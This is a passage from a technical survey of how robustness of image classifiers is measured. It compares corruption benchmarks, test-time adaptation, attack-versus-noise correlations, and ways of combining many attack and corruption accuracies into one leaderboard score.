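EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers pretrained on tens of millions of images. Both beat the best human overall, the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found for most distortions in 2018. The "best human" is a composite of the top performers on each of the six distortions, because nobody saw all six. Each top performer was one of only about six people.

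The models' lead over people comes almost entirely from the checkerboard distortion and the two distortions that cover the image with shapes or stickers. The best models and the best people perform similarly on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. At the strongest levels, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models then rely on the background, which people tend to neglect. A model that answers "boat" because some water is still visible would fail to recognise a boat in a car park.

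The pattern of mistakes also suggests different methods. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where p_o is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two observers who are each 60% accurate would agree on 52% of images by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.375. No model in the study had a κ much above 0.45 with people, where 1 would mean identical mistakes.

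Both the scores and the ranking of models differ between LAION-C and ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, about one pair in six ranks in the opposite order on LAION-C.

A model can train on a corruption and still not be robust to it. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, must have seen many noisy pictures. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested all use a frozen CLIP encoder to process images, yet none scored above 9% accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise in the tests. A low score on an old corruption is still informative, but developers who cannot search the training data should not call ImageNet-C's corruptions unseen.

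### Models that adapt during the test

Some models keep learning during testing. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way receives batches of unlabeled test images and updates its weights after each batch. Because it has no labels, the model may treat its own predictions as correct or adjust itself to make them more confident.

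One simple way to adapt a network to corrupted images leaves its weights unchanged. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using values stored during training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, so a value of 3 becomes +1. If fog halves the feature's values, the same image gives 1.5, which becomes −0.5, so later layers receive a value with the wrong sign. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on a batch of foggy images gives 1 and 0.5, and the normalised value is +1 again. Mintun and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Schneider and colleagues that this kind of adjustment can reduce corruption error.

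There is a good case for letting models adapt to a corruption during testing. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it assumes that a model has no information about a corruption even after processing many images affected by it. A harbour camera, for example, may record through the same fog all morning, which would give a model many foggy images to adapt to.

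But the adapted score doesn't measure robustness to unseen corruptions as the frozen score does, because by the last foggy image the model has already adapted to thousands of others. The adapted score also depends on the number and mix of images the model receives. For example, a hypothetical model might score 55% on fog when frozen and average 70% while adapting to 10,000 foggy images in a row. The harbour camera might get the 70%, but someone who uploads a single foggy photograph would get something closer to 55%. On a batch that mixes fog, noise and clean images, the model could score below 55%.

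Adaptation can also harm a model. Maharana and colleagues name two main risks. The model can train on its own early wrong predictions and so make more of them, and a long run of updates can erase what it originally learned. A test that resets the model before each corruption will show little of this harm.

Adapting models therefore need their own table, next to the same models' frozen scores. It should include the batch size, the order of the corruptions, whether the evaluator reset the model between them, and the accuracy on clean images at the end. RobustBench bans optimisation during classification, which would exclude many of these methods. The volunteers in the LAION-C study may also have adapted, since each saw 300 images with the same distortion, while the models they were compared with were frozen throughout. The researchers used different distortions in the warm-up to keep people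 from practising.

### Scores in 2026

Recent papers increasingly report several corruption benchmarks side by side. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, give mCE on three of them, with and without their own training method. It looks for internal units whose output changes little when an image is corrupted, and adds altered copies of those units during training:

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
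|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50, with their method | 72.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and their method | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training recipe | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

Each column has its own baseline, so the scores are comparable down a column but not across a row. The modern recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and better optimisation, improves the same ResNet-50 by more than ten points on all three benchmarks. That is much better evidence of general progress than a gain on ImageNet-C alone. Adding the new method to AugMix lowers the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raises it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. The method also uses corrupted images to choose its units, so readers need to know which corruptions it used before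 calling any of the test set unseen.

With this method, ConvNeXt-base scores 50.7 on ImageNet-C, which means it makes about half as many errors as AlexNet. ConvNeXt-base is a standard research network trained on ImageNet, so this result does not show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. The LAION-C comparison includes larger models, but two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, and the top score of 67.5% dates from 2025.

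## Whether one robustness test can stand in for another

An evaluator who cannot run every test needs to know which results predict others. To find out, researchers usually run two tests on many models and compare the scores. They report either a rank correlation or an R². The rank correlation is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. R² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other explains. Some pairs of tests agree closely and others not at all, and the level of agreement can change with the choice of models.

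### Attacks and random noise

Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that attacks and random noise cause errors for the same reason: the boundary between two classes is close to the image. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at l_2 distance d, and an evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. The error rate is therefore

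$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a total l_2 size of about 5.5. If it causes an error on 1% of draws, the boundary is only 0.23 away, well within the usual attack budget of 0.5. Real boundaries curve, but a theorem about Gaussian noise gives a similar result for any shape: at least half of the noisy images lie within σΦ^{-1}(1 − μ) of an error.

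The same formula explains why a noise test is a poor substitute for an attack. If the boundary is exactly 0.5 away, noise causes an error in about three of every ten million draws. An evaluator who sees no errors in 1,000 draws cannot distinguish this image from one whose boundary is 0.35 away, on which an attacker could fool the model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared the two kinds of test on 229 models. They measured probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations in a ball that leave the right answer unchanged:

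$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=P_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where δ is a random perturbation from a ball of radius γ around the image. These are results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from an l_∞ ball. The last two columns multiply PR by clean accuracy, to give the share of all test images that a network gets right both before and after the noise:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.12 | All images, γ = 0.03 | All images, γ = 0.12 |
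|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | – | 99.4 | 85.3 | 92.8 | 79.6 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD, a variant of PGD | 87.6 | 44.8 | 99.6 | 94.7 | 87.2 | 82.9 |

The ordinary network has a probabilistic robustness of 97.6% at the smallest radius, yet AutoAttack fools it on every image. Geometry predicts a gap this wide. If a flat boundary depends equally on all 3,072 colour values, the worst l_∞ change moves the image 96 times as far towards it as one standard deviation of uniform noise from the same ball. The flat-boundary model fails at the largest radius, where noise leaves only 47.1% of the network's answers unchanged. Noise is as likely to push an image away from a flat boundary as towards it, so at least half the answers would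 stay the same if the boundary were flat.

An attack score gives some information about robustness to noise, because true robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under random noise from the same perturbation ball. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it, and they concluded that the improvement generally comes "for free".

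That conclusion depends on measuring PR only on the images that each network classifies correctly before noise is added. An adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy therefore does not reduce its PR. Over all test images, the network trained on Gaussian noise beats the PGD network by nine points at the smallest radius and matches it at the largest. A developer who expects only random noise would have little reason to prefer PGD training.

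### Why fog and contrast behave differently

Some natural corruptions do not resemble random noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains why corruptions have different effects by splitting images into low-frequency waves, which carry broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves, which carry fine texture. When the researchers added single waves to test images, ordinary networks were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarially trained networks resisted high frequencies much better but were more sensitive to the lowest ones.

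This fits the results on corruptions. Adversarial training helped against noise and blur, which mainly affect fine detail, but hurt accuracy on fog and reduced contrast. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the image's mean brightness m:

$$x'=m+c\,(x-m),\qquad x'-x=(c-1)(x-m).$$

Lowering the contrast of a photograph changes it by a scaled copy of the image itself. Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, so most of the change is too. Lower contrast also weakens edges, so that if the contrast falls to a tenth, an edge with a brightness step of 60/255 becomes a step of 6/255. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 has learned to keep its answer when pixels shift by that much, so it may miss the edge.

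*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) found that adversarial training is a strong defence against corruptions if the developer chooses a suitable maximum perturbation size, typically much smaller than usual. It also found that networks trained on Gaussian noise of one strength can overfit to that strength.

A network that does well on corruptions can have almost no robustness to standard attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests robust models on new kinds of images and attacks, included a ResNet-18 from Kireev and colleagues that scored 80.3% on corrupted and otherwise shifted images but 0.1% under l_∞ attacks of 8/255. A ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training scored 64.6% and 49.4% on the same two tests. The training methods differ in more than their perturbation budgets,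 so the budget may not account for the whole gap. The top model on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard at the time scored 83.5% on the shifted images and 1.0% under attack.

Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, likewise found that existing methods for handling shifted data leave models vulnerable to attacks, so a good score on corruptions cannot replace testing against attacks.

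### Two studies that seem to disagree

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, found very high correlations between attack scores and corruption scores. They took 6,466 small network designs, trained each with the same PGD procedure and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. These are the rank correlations between accuracy under 8/255 PGD and accuracy on the most severe version of each corruption:

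| Corruption | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Snow | 0.989 |
| JPEG compression | 0.984 |
| Motion blur | 0.980 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.961 |
| Impulse noise | 0.936 |
| Fog | 0.918 |
| Contrast | −0.574 |

The other eight corruptions all have correlations above 0.96. The correlation for contrast is negative, which fits the idea that networks that are insensitive to small pixel differences recognize objects less well when contrast is low. Given this result, Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that searching for designs with high robust accuracy also ensures robustness to shifted data.

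Li and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different collection of models. On CIFAR-10, they found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on the original test images and standard accuracy on shifted ones. Two of their networks had almost identical robust accuracies, 64.8% and 64.7%, but scored 70.6% and 77.2% on shifted images. The network that did better on shifted images also had the higher clean accuracy, 93.6% compared with 88.5%.

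The studies can both be right because their models vary in different ways. Wu and colleagues changed only the design of the network. Better designs raised both clean and robust accuracy, which had a rank correlation of 0.985, so clean accuracy could explain most of the agreement between attack and corruption results. Li and colleagues' models also differ in training method, training data and settings, and many of these choices raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

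Even the closest correlations are less useful for choosing among the best models. Wu and colleagues note that clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker designs but less well near the top. The training method also affects which test is informative. Other researchers had trained the same designs in the ordinary way, and the PGD accuracies of those networks had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with those of the adversarially trained versions, compared with 0.97 for clean accuracies. A developer looking for a design to train adversarially would learn much more from the ordinary network's clean accuracy than from its PGD accuracy.

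### Random and optimised versions of the same distortion

ImageNet-UA offers a more controlled comparison, because an evaluator can run the same distortion with random or optimised settings. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues did this for six ResNet-50 networks and compared the results with mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

| Training | Accuracy, random settings | Mean corruption error | Accuracy, optimised settings (UA2) |
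|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| l_2 attacks | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |
| l_∞ attacks | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |

Models that do better on ImageNet-C also tend to be more accurate when the distortions' settings are chosen at random, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (counting lower corruption error as better). When an attacker optimises the settings, the correlation is −0.66, because the two adversarially trained networks move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The snow, wood grain and other distortions are the same in both cases. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the optimised versions behave more like l_p attacks than like natural corruptions.

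Six networks are too few for a precise correlation, and clean accuracy again explains much of the pattern. The l_2-trained network classifies 56.1% of unaltered images correctly and 43.2% under random distortions, so it keeps 77% of its clean accuracy, compared with 73% for the ordinary network. It started from a much lower accuracy, but adversarial training did not make it more fragile under these distortions. All three augmentation methods improved both scores, so the negative correlation does not mean that improving one must worsen the other.

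### From known attacks to unseen ones

Li and colleagues tested most of their 706 models against six attacks that the models had not trained on. Robust accuracy under the training attack predicted accuracy under larger budgets and other l_p norms fairly well, with an R² above 0.7 in every comparison. It also predicted accuracy under recolouring attacks. But for CIFAR-10 models trained on l_∞ attacks, the R² was close to zero for the warping attack StAdv and the perceptual attack LPA.

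Models can therefore rank very differently from one test to another. One of the leading CIFAR-10 models scored 70.7% under the l_∞ attack it was trained on and averaged 35.8% over the six unseen attacks. An older model, trained with hypersphere embedding, scored 53.8% under the training attack but averaged 46.2% over the unseen ones. It ranked 70th for the training attack and third when Li and colleagues combined unseen attacks with shifted images.

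Some of the surprising scores need checking with stronger attacks. The benchmark's fast attack noticeably overestimated the l_∞ robustness of only two models, one of which was trained with MMA, another method that did better than expected on unseen attacks. Li and colleagues corrected the l_∞ score using a stronger attack, but they ran no equivalent check on their warping and recolouring tests, where gradient masking that weakens one attack may also weaken another.

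### Attacking images that are already corrupted

Li and colleagues also attacked images that were already foggy, noisy or otherwise different from the training data. The 23 kinds of shift they used were the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and four alternative versions each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some versions contain newly collected photographs of the same classes, and others contain drawings and other artwork.

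For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy on the shifted ones with an R² above 0.9, which suggests that an evaluator could estimate many of these results from a straight line. The fit was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions. It weakened further when Li and colleagues excluded the poorest models, so the line is least reliable for the models a developer is most likely to use.

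One network's robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of nine, and by 43 points under impulse noise, compared with an average of 12. It had ranked 22nd on the original images, and an evaluator relying on the line would have missed the failure. Li and colleagues do not explain the drops.

They also extended each line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images:

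$$\text{predicted ceiling}=\text{slope}\times100+\text{intercept}.$$

For attacked fog on ImageNet, the slope is about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on clear images would bring only one more point in fog. These are the ceilings for the averages, next to the best score among the leading models that Li and colleagues list:

| Training | Shifted images: ceiling | Shifted images: best | Unseen attacks: ceiling | Unseen attacks: best |
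|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ | 66 | 44.4 | 52 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 71 | 60.8 | 35 | 36.7 |
| ImageNet, l_∞ | 43 | 23.6 | 52 | 30.1 |

The ceilings are extrapolations to 100% robust accuracy on the original images, and a model can exceed them. In the l_2 row, the best model has already passed the ceiling for unseen attacks with a robust accuracy of 85% on the original images. A ceiling also means little where the R² is near zero, because the line has almost no predictive value. The low slopes are better evidence. They suggest that further gains from the same training methods will carry over only partly to shifted images and unseen attacks, but a new method could have a different slope.

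### What a larger training set predicts

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used ImageNet-C, artistic renditions, random perturbations, manipulated objects and two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image. They describe all of these as attacks, but none uses the model's gradients, so the results are closer to corruption scores than to robust accuracy.

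Their measure is the share of initially correct images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, the fitted line for a training set of N images is

$$\text{failure rate}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}N,$$

in percent. It predicts a failure rate of about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest, so each tenfold increase in data goes with an improvement of about three points. A tenfold increase in model size goes with an improvement of 13.4 points. Since larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation between the two sizes is 0.59), the slope for data partly reflects model size.

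Individual models are often far from the line. The line predicts a failure rate of about 30% for the largest DINOv2 model, but its actual rate was 10.3%. This was the lowest rate, even though competing models with nearly the same score had trained on about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues credit careful selection of DINOv2's training images, but the study did not vary selection alone.

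The DINOv2 results are also a reason not to treat broad robustness as protection from attackers. The next-largest DINOv2 model came a close second in this study, but a DINOv2 model of the same size had zero accuracy under Kaufmann and colleagues' stronger l_∞ attacks.

### Comparing models and changing one model

A correlation across models does not say what will happen when a developer changes one of them. Consider three invented networks, each trained with a small and a large attack budget:

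| Network | Small budget: attack / fog accuracy | Large budget: attack / fog accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 50 | 40 / 45 |
| B | 40 / 60 | 50 / 55 |
| C | 50 / 70 | 60 / 65 |

Across the six models, attack accuracy and fog accuracy have a correlation of 0.66. The positive correlation comes from differences between networks, with C better than A at everything. An evaluator could therefore use attack accuracy to guess which of two unfamiliar models does better in fog, but a developer could not improve fog accuracy by raising the budget, which lowers it for every network.

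A change in training can move other robustness scores in different directions while barely changing accuracy under the training attack. Li and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 with standard l_∞ training and another that added variation regularisation, which penalises unstable features. Their accuracies under the training attack were almost the same, 49.4% and 48.9%. The regularised network had higher average accuracy over unseen attacks (31.0%, compared with 27.9%) but lower accuracy on shifted images without an attack (56.4%, compared with 64.6%).

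To measure such effects, Li and colleagues compare a model's score with the score that the line predicts:

$$R'(f)=R_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{original}}(f)\big),$$

where β is the fitted line. A positive R′ means that a model does better on the new test than others with the same original score. By this measure, making a model larger helped on attacked images from shifted datasets but hurt on unseen attacks. Larger models still did better on unseen attacks in absolute terms, just by less than their gains under the training attack would predict.

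Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks with geometric masks on half of the training images. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks with new colours. Six people identified images under one of the masks with over 93% accuracy at every opacity tested, so the objects were still recognisable. An evaluator who had tested only new shapes would have concluded that the training worked for masks in general.

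### Where an evaluator can save compute

Robust accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will do on natural corruptions, and skipping the corruption test saves little compute. Fifteen corruptions at five severities take 75 forward passes per image. ImageNet-UA's eight core attacks take 740 optimisation steps, or about 1,480 forward and backward passes. AutoAttack can take almost 6,700 passes on a very robust model, so the corruption test takes about 1% as many.

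Using a faster attack saves more time. For their repeated evaluations, Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack. On RobustBench's models, the robust accuracies measured with MM5 differed from those measured with AutoAttack by 0.16 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. MM5 is therefore accurate enough to screen many versions of a model, but the final version still needs to be tested with AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

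Choosing the order of the tests well can also save time. An evaluator who needs a union accuracy of at least 30% can stop as soon as one attack brings a model's accuracy below that. It makes sense to start with attacks whose results are hard to predict from past tests, such as warping for a model trained on l_∞ changes, because they are the most likely to reveal an unexpected failure.

Measuring robust accuracy on new images also usually requires labels, but a correlation may let evaluators estimate it without them. Li and colleagues found that how often two robust models agree on attacked images from the original dataset predicts how often they agree on attacked images from a shifted one. The R² was 0.99 for newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.95 for impulse noise. Computing agreement requires no correct labels, so an evaluator with a pool of models and unlabelled images from a new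 camera could estimate robust accuracy on those images. The evaluator would still have to run the attacks, and the estimate could be wrong for a model that departs from the pool's usual pattern.

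## Combining many results into one score

A full evaluation produces dozens of accuracies, one for each attack at each budget and one for each corruption at each severity. Leaderboards combine these into a single number, and the method they use can determine which model ranks first.

### Four kinds of score

Suppose an evaluator has run m attacks, and a_k is the model's accuracy under attack k. The evaluator can report the average of these accuracies, the lowest of them, or the union accuracy U, which counts only images that survive every attack. The three always come in the same order:

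$$U\;\le\;\min_k a_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k.$$

The lowest accuracy measures robustness when the attacker must use the same attack on every image, while union accuracy measures it when the attacker can choose a different attack for each image.

Normalised scores, the fourth kind, allow for the difficulty of each attack. They divide a model's accuracy by a reference accuracy, usually that of a model trained directly on the attack in question. Here are two invented models under three attacks:

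| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 80% | 50% | 20% | | |
| Model X, accuracy | 60% | 40% | 5% | 35.0% | 5% |
| Model Y, accuracy | 50% | 30% | 15% | 31.7% | 15% |
| Model X, share of reference | 75% | 80% | 25% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Model Y, share of reference | 62.5% | 60% | 75% | 65.8% | 60% |

Model X has the higher plain average, but model Y scores higher after normalisation because it comes much closer to the reference on the hardest attack.

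Dai and colleagues argue for normalising because a single very hard attack can dominate the union. If even the best model can only guess under that attack, every model's union accuracy will be no better than guessing, however well it does on the other attacks. But normalising can reward guessing. A CIFAR-10 model that gave every image the same label would be right 10% of the time under any attack, which is half the reference accuracy for attack 3.

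### What happens when an evaluator adds an attack

Let r_{i,k} be 1 if image i survives attack k, and 0 otherwise. Adding an attack to the union gives

$$U_{m+1}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,m},\,r_{i,m+1}\}\;\le\;U_m,$$

because an image that has already failed cannot recover, while one that has survived so far may still fail. The lowest accuracy can likewise only fall or stay the same. The average can move either way:

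$$\bar a_{m+1}=\bar a_m+\frac{a_{m+1}-\bar a_m}{m+1}.$$

Adding an attack raises a model's average accuracy whenever the model does better on it than on the earlier attacks on average, so a developer can improve the score by adding easy attacks. Near-duplicate attacks also distort the average. Two similar JPEG attacks count twice in it, but they lower union accuracy (the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every attack) little more than one of them would.

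A union score over three attacks is not comparable with one over twelve, and an evaluator who runs more attacks will usually report a lower score. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average multi-norm worst-case gap of 23.5 points for ten leading models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l_∞ leaderboard. The standard deviation between models was only 1.8 points, so the gap affects the general level of the scores more than their order, though it could still swap the ranks of models a point or two apart.

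### Seven models in RAMP's comparison

Jiang and Singh tested seven CIFAR-10 models of the same size on natural corruptions and six attacks that they treat as unseen. One model, Winninghand, is a specialist that Diffenderfer and colleagues designed in 2021 to handle corruptions. The l_0 attack may change up to nine pixels by any amount. The corruption column is an average over types and severities, and the last three columns combine the six attacks:

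| Model | Corruptions | Snow | Elastic | JPEG | Gabor | Fog | l_0 | Average | Lowest | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1-trained | 78.2 | 22.9 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 40.5 | 41.4 | 79.0 | 46.9 | 22.9 | 12.8 |
| l_2-trained | 77.2 | 26.1 | 53.2 | 45.4 | 44.1 | 48.7 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 16.2 |
| l_∞-trained | 73.4 | 32.9 | 56.6 | 33.4 | 53.8 | 44.7 | 55.5 | 46.2 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Winninghand | **91.1** | 18.3 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
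| E-AT | 71.5 | 35.3 | 55.7 | 60.3 | 50.7 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 21.9 |
| MAX | 71.0 | 35.4 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 49.8 | 42.9 | 56.2 | 49.6 | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| RAMP | 75.5 | 40.2 | 60.3 | 56.1 | 52.9 | 40.5 | 55.5 | **50.9** | **40.2** | **26.1** |

The l_2-trained model has a higher average accuracy than the l_∞-trained model (47.5% vs. 46.2%) but a lower union accuracy (16.2% vs. 19.1%). It is 12 points more accurate on both l_0 and JPEG, which raises its average. Snow is the hardest attack for both models, and the l_∞-trained model is almost seven points more accurate on it.

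Removing one attack from the average can move a model from last place to first. Winninghand has the lowest average because the JPEG attack fools it on every image. Without JPEG, its average would be 51.2%, the highest of the seven, with RAMP second at 49.9%. The l_∞-trained model would also overtake the l_2-trained one, by 48.7% to 47.9%.

The union ranking is more stable here. Removing JPEG would move Winninghand from last to first on the average but leave it last on the union. Without JPEG, its union accuracy could be at most 12.6%, its score on Elastic. The other models have at least 12.8% with JPEG included, and removing an attack cannot lower union accuracy.

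RAMP leads on all three attack scores but comes fourth on corruptions. Combining corruption accuracy and union accuracy into one score requires a weight for each. With equal weights, RAMP scores 50.8% and Winninghand 45.6%. Winninghand moves ahead once corruption accuracy has more than about 63% of the weight. A developer of a wildlife camera might reasonably choose such a weight, because nobody is likely to attack the camera, but a developer of an upload filter could not ignore Winninghand's union accuracy of zero.

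On a smaller network, ResNet-18, RAMP again leads on the union, with 25.9% compared with 20.6% for MAX. Its lead on the average is only 0.2 points, and MAX does better on corruptions, 75.1% to 74.3%. The evidence for RAMP's advantage is therefore stronger on the union than on universal robustness as a whole.

### How weights change the order

Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on 21 attacks, choose weights to represent a particular setting. On CIFAR-10, they give each of the three l_p attacks a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 a weight of 1, so the two groups count equally. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they instead give snow, fog and blur a weight of 6 each, to represent the conditions a self-driving car would meet.

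These are their CIFAR-10 results for four training methods. The last column is calculated from their group averages and gives all 21 attacks the same weight:

| Method | Three l_p attacks | Other 18 attacks | Published weighting | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of attacks | 53.95 | 48.51 | 51.23 | 49.29 |
| SAT (random attack) | 53.81 | 49.00 | 51.41 | 49.69 |
| PCGrad (all attacks at every step) | 53.78 | 50.36 | 52.07 | 50.85 |
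| CAS (their own method) | 52.91 | 50.67 | 51.79 | 50.99 |

PCGrad scores highest under the published weighting and CAS under equal weights. Training on the attacks in a fixed order ranks first on the l_p attacks but last on both overall scores. The gaps between PCGrad and CAS are smaller than CAS's standard deviation of 0.35 points across runs, so neither overall score shows a clear winner.

Weights like these are useful if evaluators choose them for a stated purpose before seeing the results. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the budgets of the non-l_p attacks until most of them left an already robust CIFAR-10 model with 20% to 60% accuracy. This avoids attacks that are trivial or impossible to withstand, but the general level of the scores then partly reflects the adjustment, so an average of 51% here is not comparable with a UA2 of 51%.

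### How budgets change the order

With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, E-AT's mean accuracy over the three norms is 54.6% and RAMP's is 53.4%. When Jiang and Singh retrained and tested the models with an l_2 budget of 1.5 instead of 0.5, RAMP led by 43.9% to 39.8%. When they instead set the l_∞ budget to 16/255 and kept the other two at their usual values, E-AT was 5.7 points ahead on the mean but 6.3 points behind on the union.

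Carlini and colleagues, cited by Scionis and colleagues, recommended testing at several budgets because evaluators who use one fixed budget can mistake a failed attack for real robustness. A single budget can also be unusually easy to withstand. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues chose six budgets for the Elastic attack in 2019, ranging from 0.125 to 8, and Jiang and Singh ran it at the smallest.

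### UAR and mUAR

Kang and colleagues designed their scores for the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA to cover a range of budgets and account for the difficulty of each attack. They begin with adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), which is the best accuracy a model adversarially trained against attack A can achieve when tested against A with budget ε. The training budget may differ from ε, because a different one sometimes works better.

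For the main benchmark, which uses 100 ImageNet classes, they chose six budgets for each attack as follows:

1. Find the smallest budget worth testing. This is the largest ε at which a model trained on the attack still scores within three points of the 87% that an ordinary model reaches on unattacked images.
2. Find the largest. This is the smallest ε that brings the trained model below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.
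3. Start from the smallest budget and keep doubling it up to the largest, measuring ATA each time.
4. Choose the six budgets whose ATA values are closest, in total absolute difference, to those of the l_∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (out of 255).

For Gabor noise, the ten candidate budgets range from 6.25 to 3,200. The procedure selects 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. It skips the middle of the range because the budgets are meant to match the difficulty of the l_∞ attack, and evenly spaced budgets would not do that.

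The range of budgets has to be wide because results from weak attacks can be misleading. One model trained on l_2 attacks seemed to resist the Elastic attack well at small budgets, but tests at larger budgets showed that its l_2 robustness had not carried over to Elastic.

A model's Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) against attack A is its total accuracy over the six budgets, divided by the total ATA:

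$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

These are the reference values for three attacks:

| Attack | ATA at the six budgets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1, 12.9 | 362.8 |
| JPEG | 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8, 1.1 | 356.2 |
| Fog | 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9, 64.7 | 449.6 |

A model that averages 30% accuracy over the six budgets has a total of 180. Its UAR is 100 × 180/356.2 = 50.5 against JPEG and 100 × 180/449.6 = 40.0 against fog. The score is lower for fog because training directly against the attack can give much higher accuracy there than for JPEG. The table also shows that matching budgets to the l_∞ attack worked well for JPEG but not for the strongest fog.

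The mean score, mUAR, averages UAR over the benchmark's six test attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac16\big[\mathrm{UAR}(l_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big].$$

The score leaves out the l_∞ and l_2 attacks because developers commonly train on those. Because Kang and colleagues published the ATA values, an evaluator can compute the score with only 36 attack runs and no training.

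Their results show why robustness to the training attack needs a separate score. Training budgets here are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR(l_∞) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l_∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
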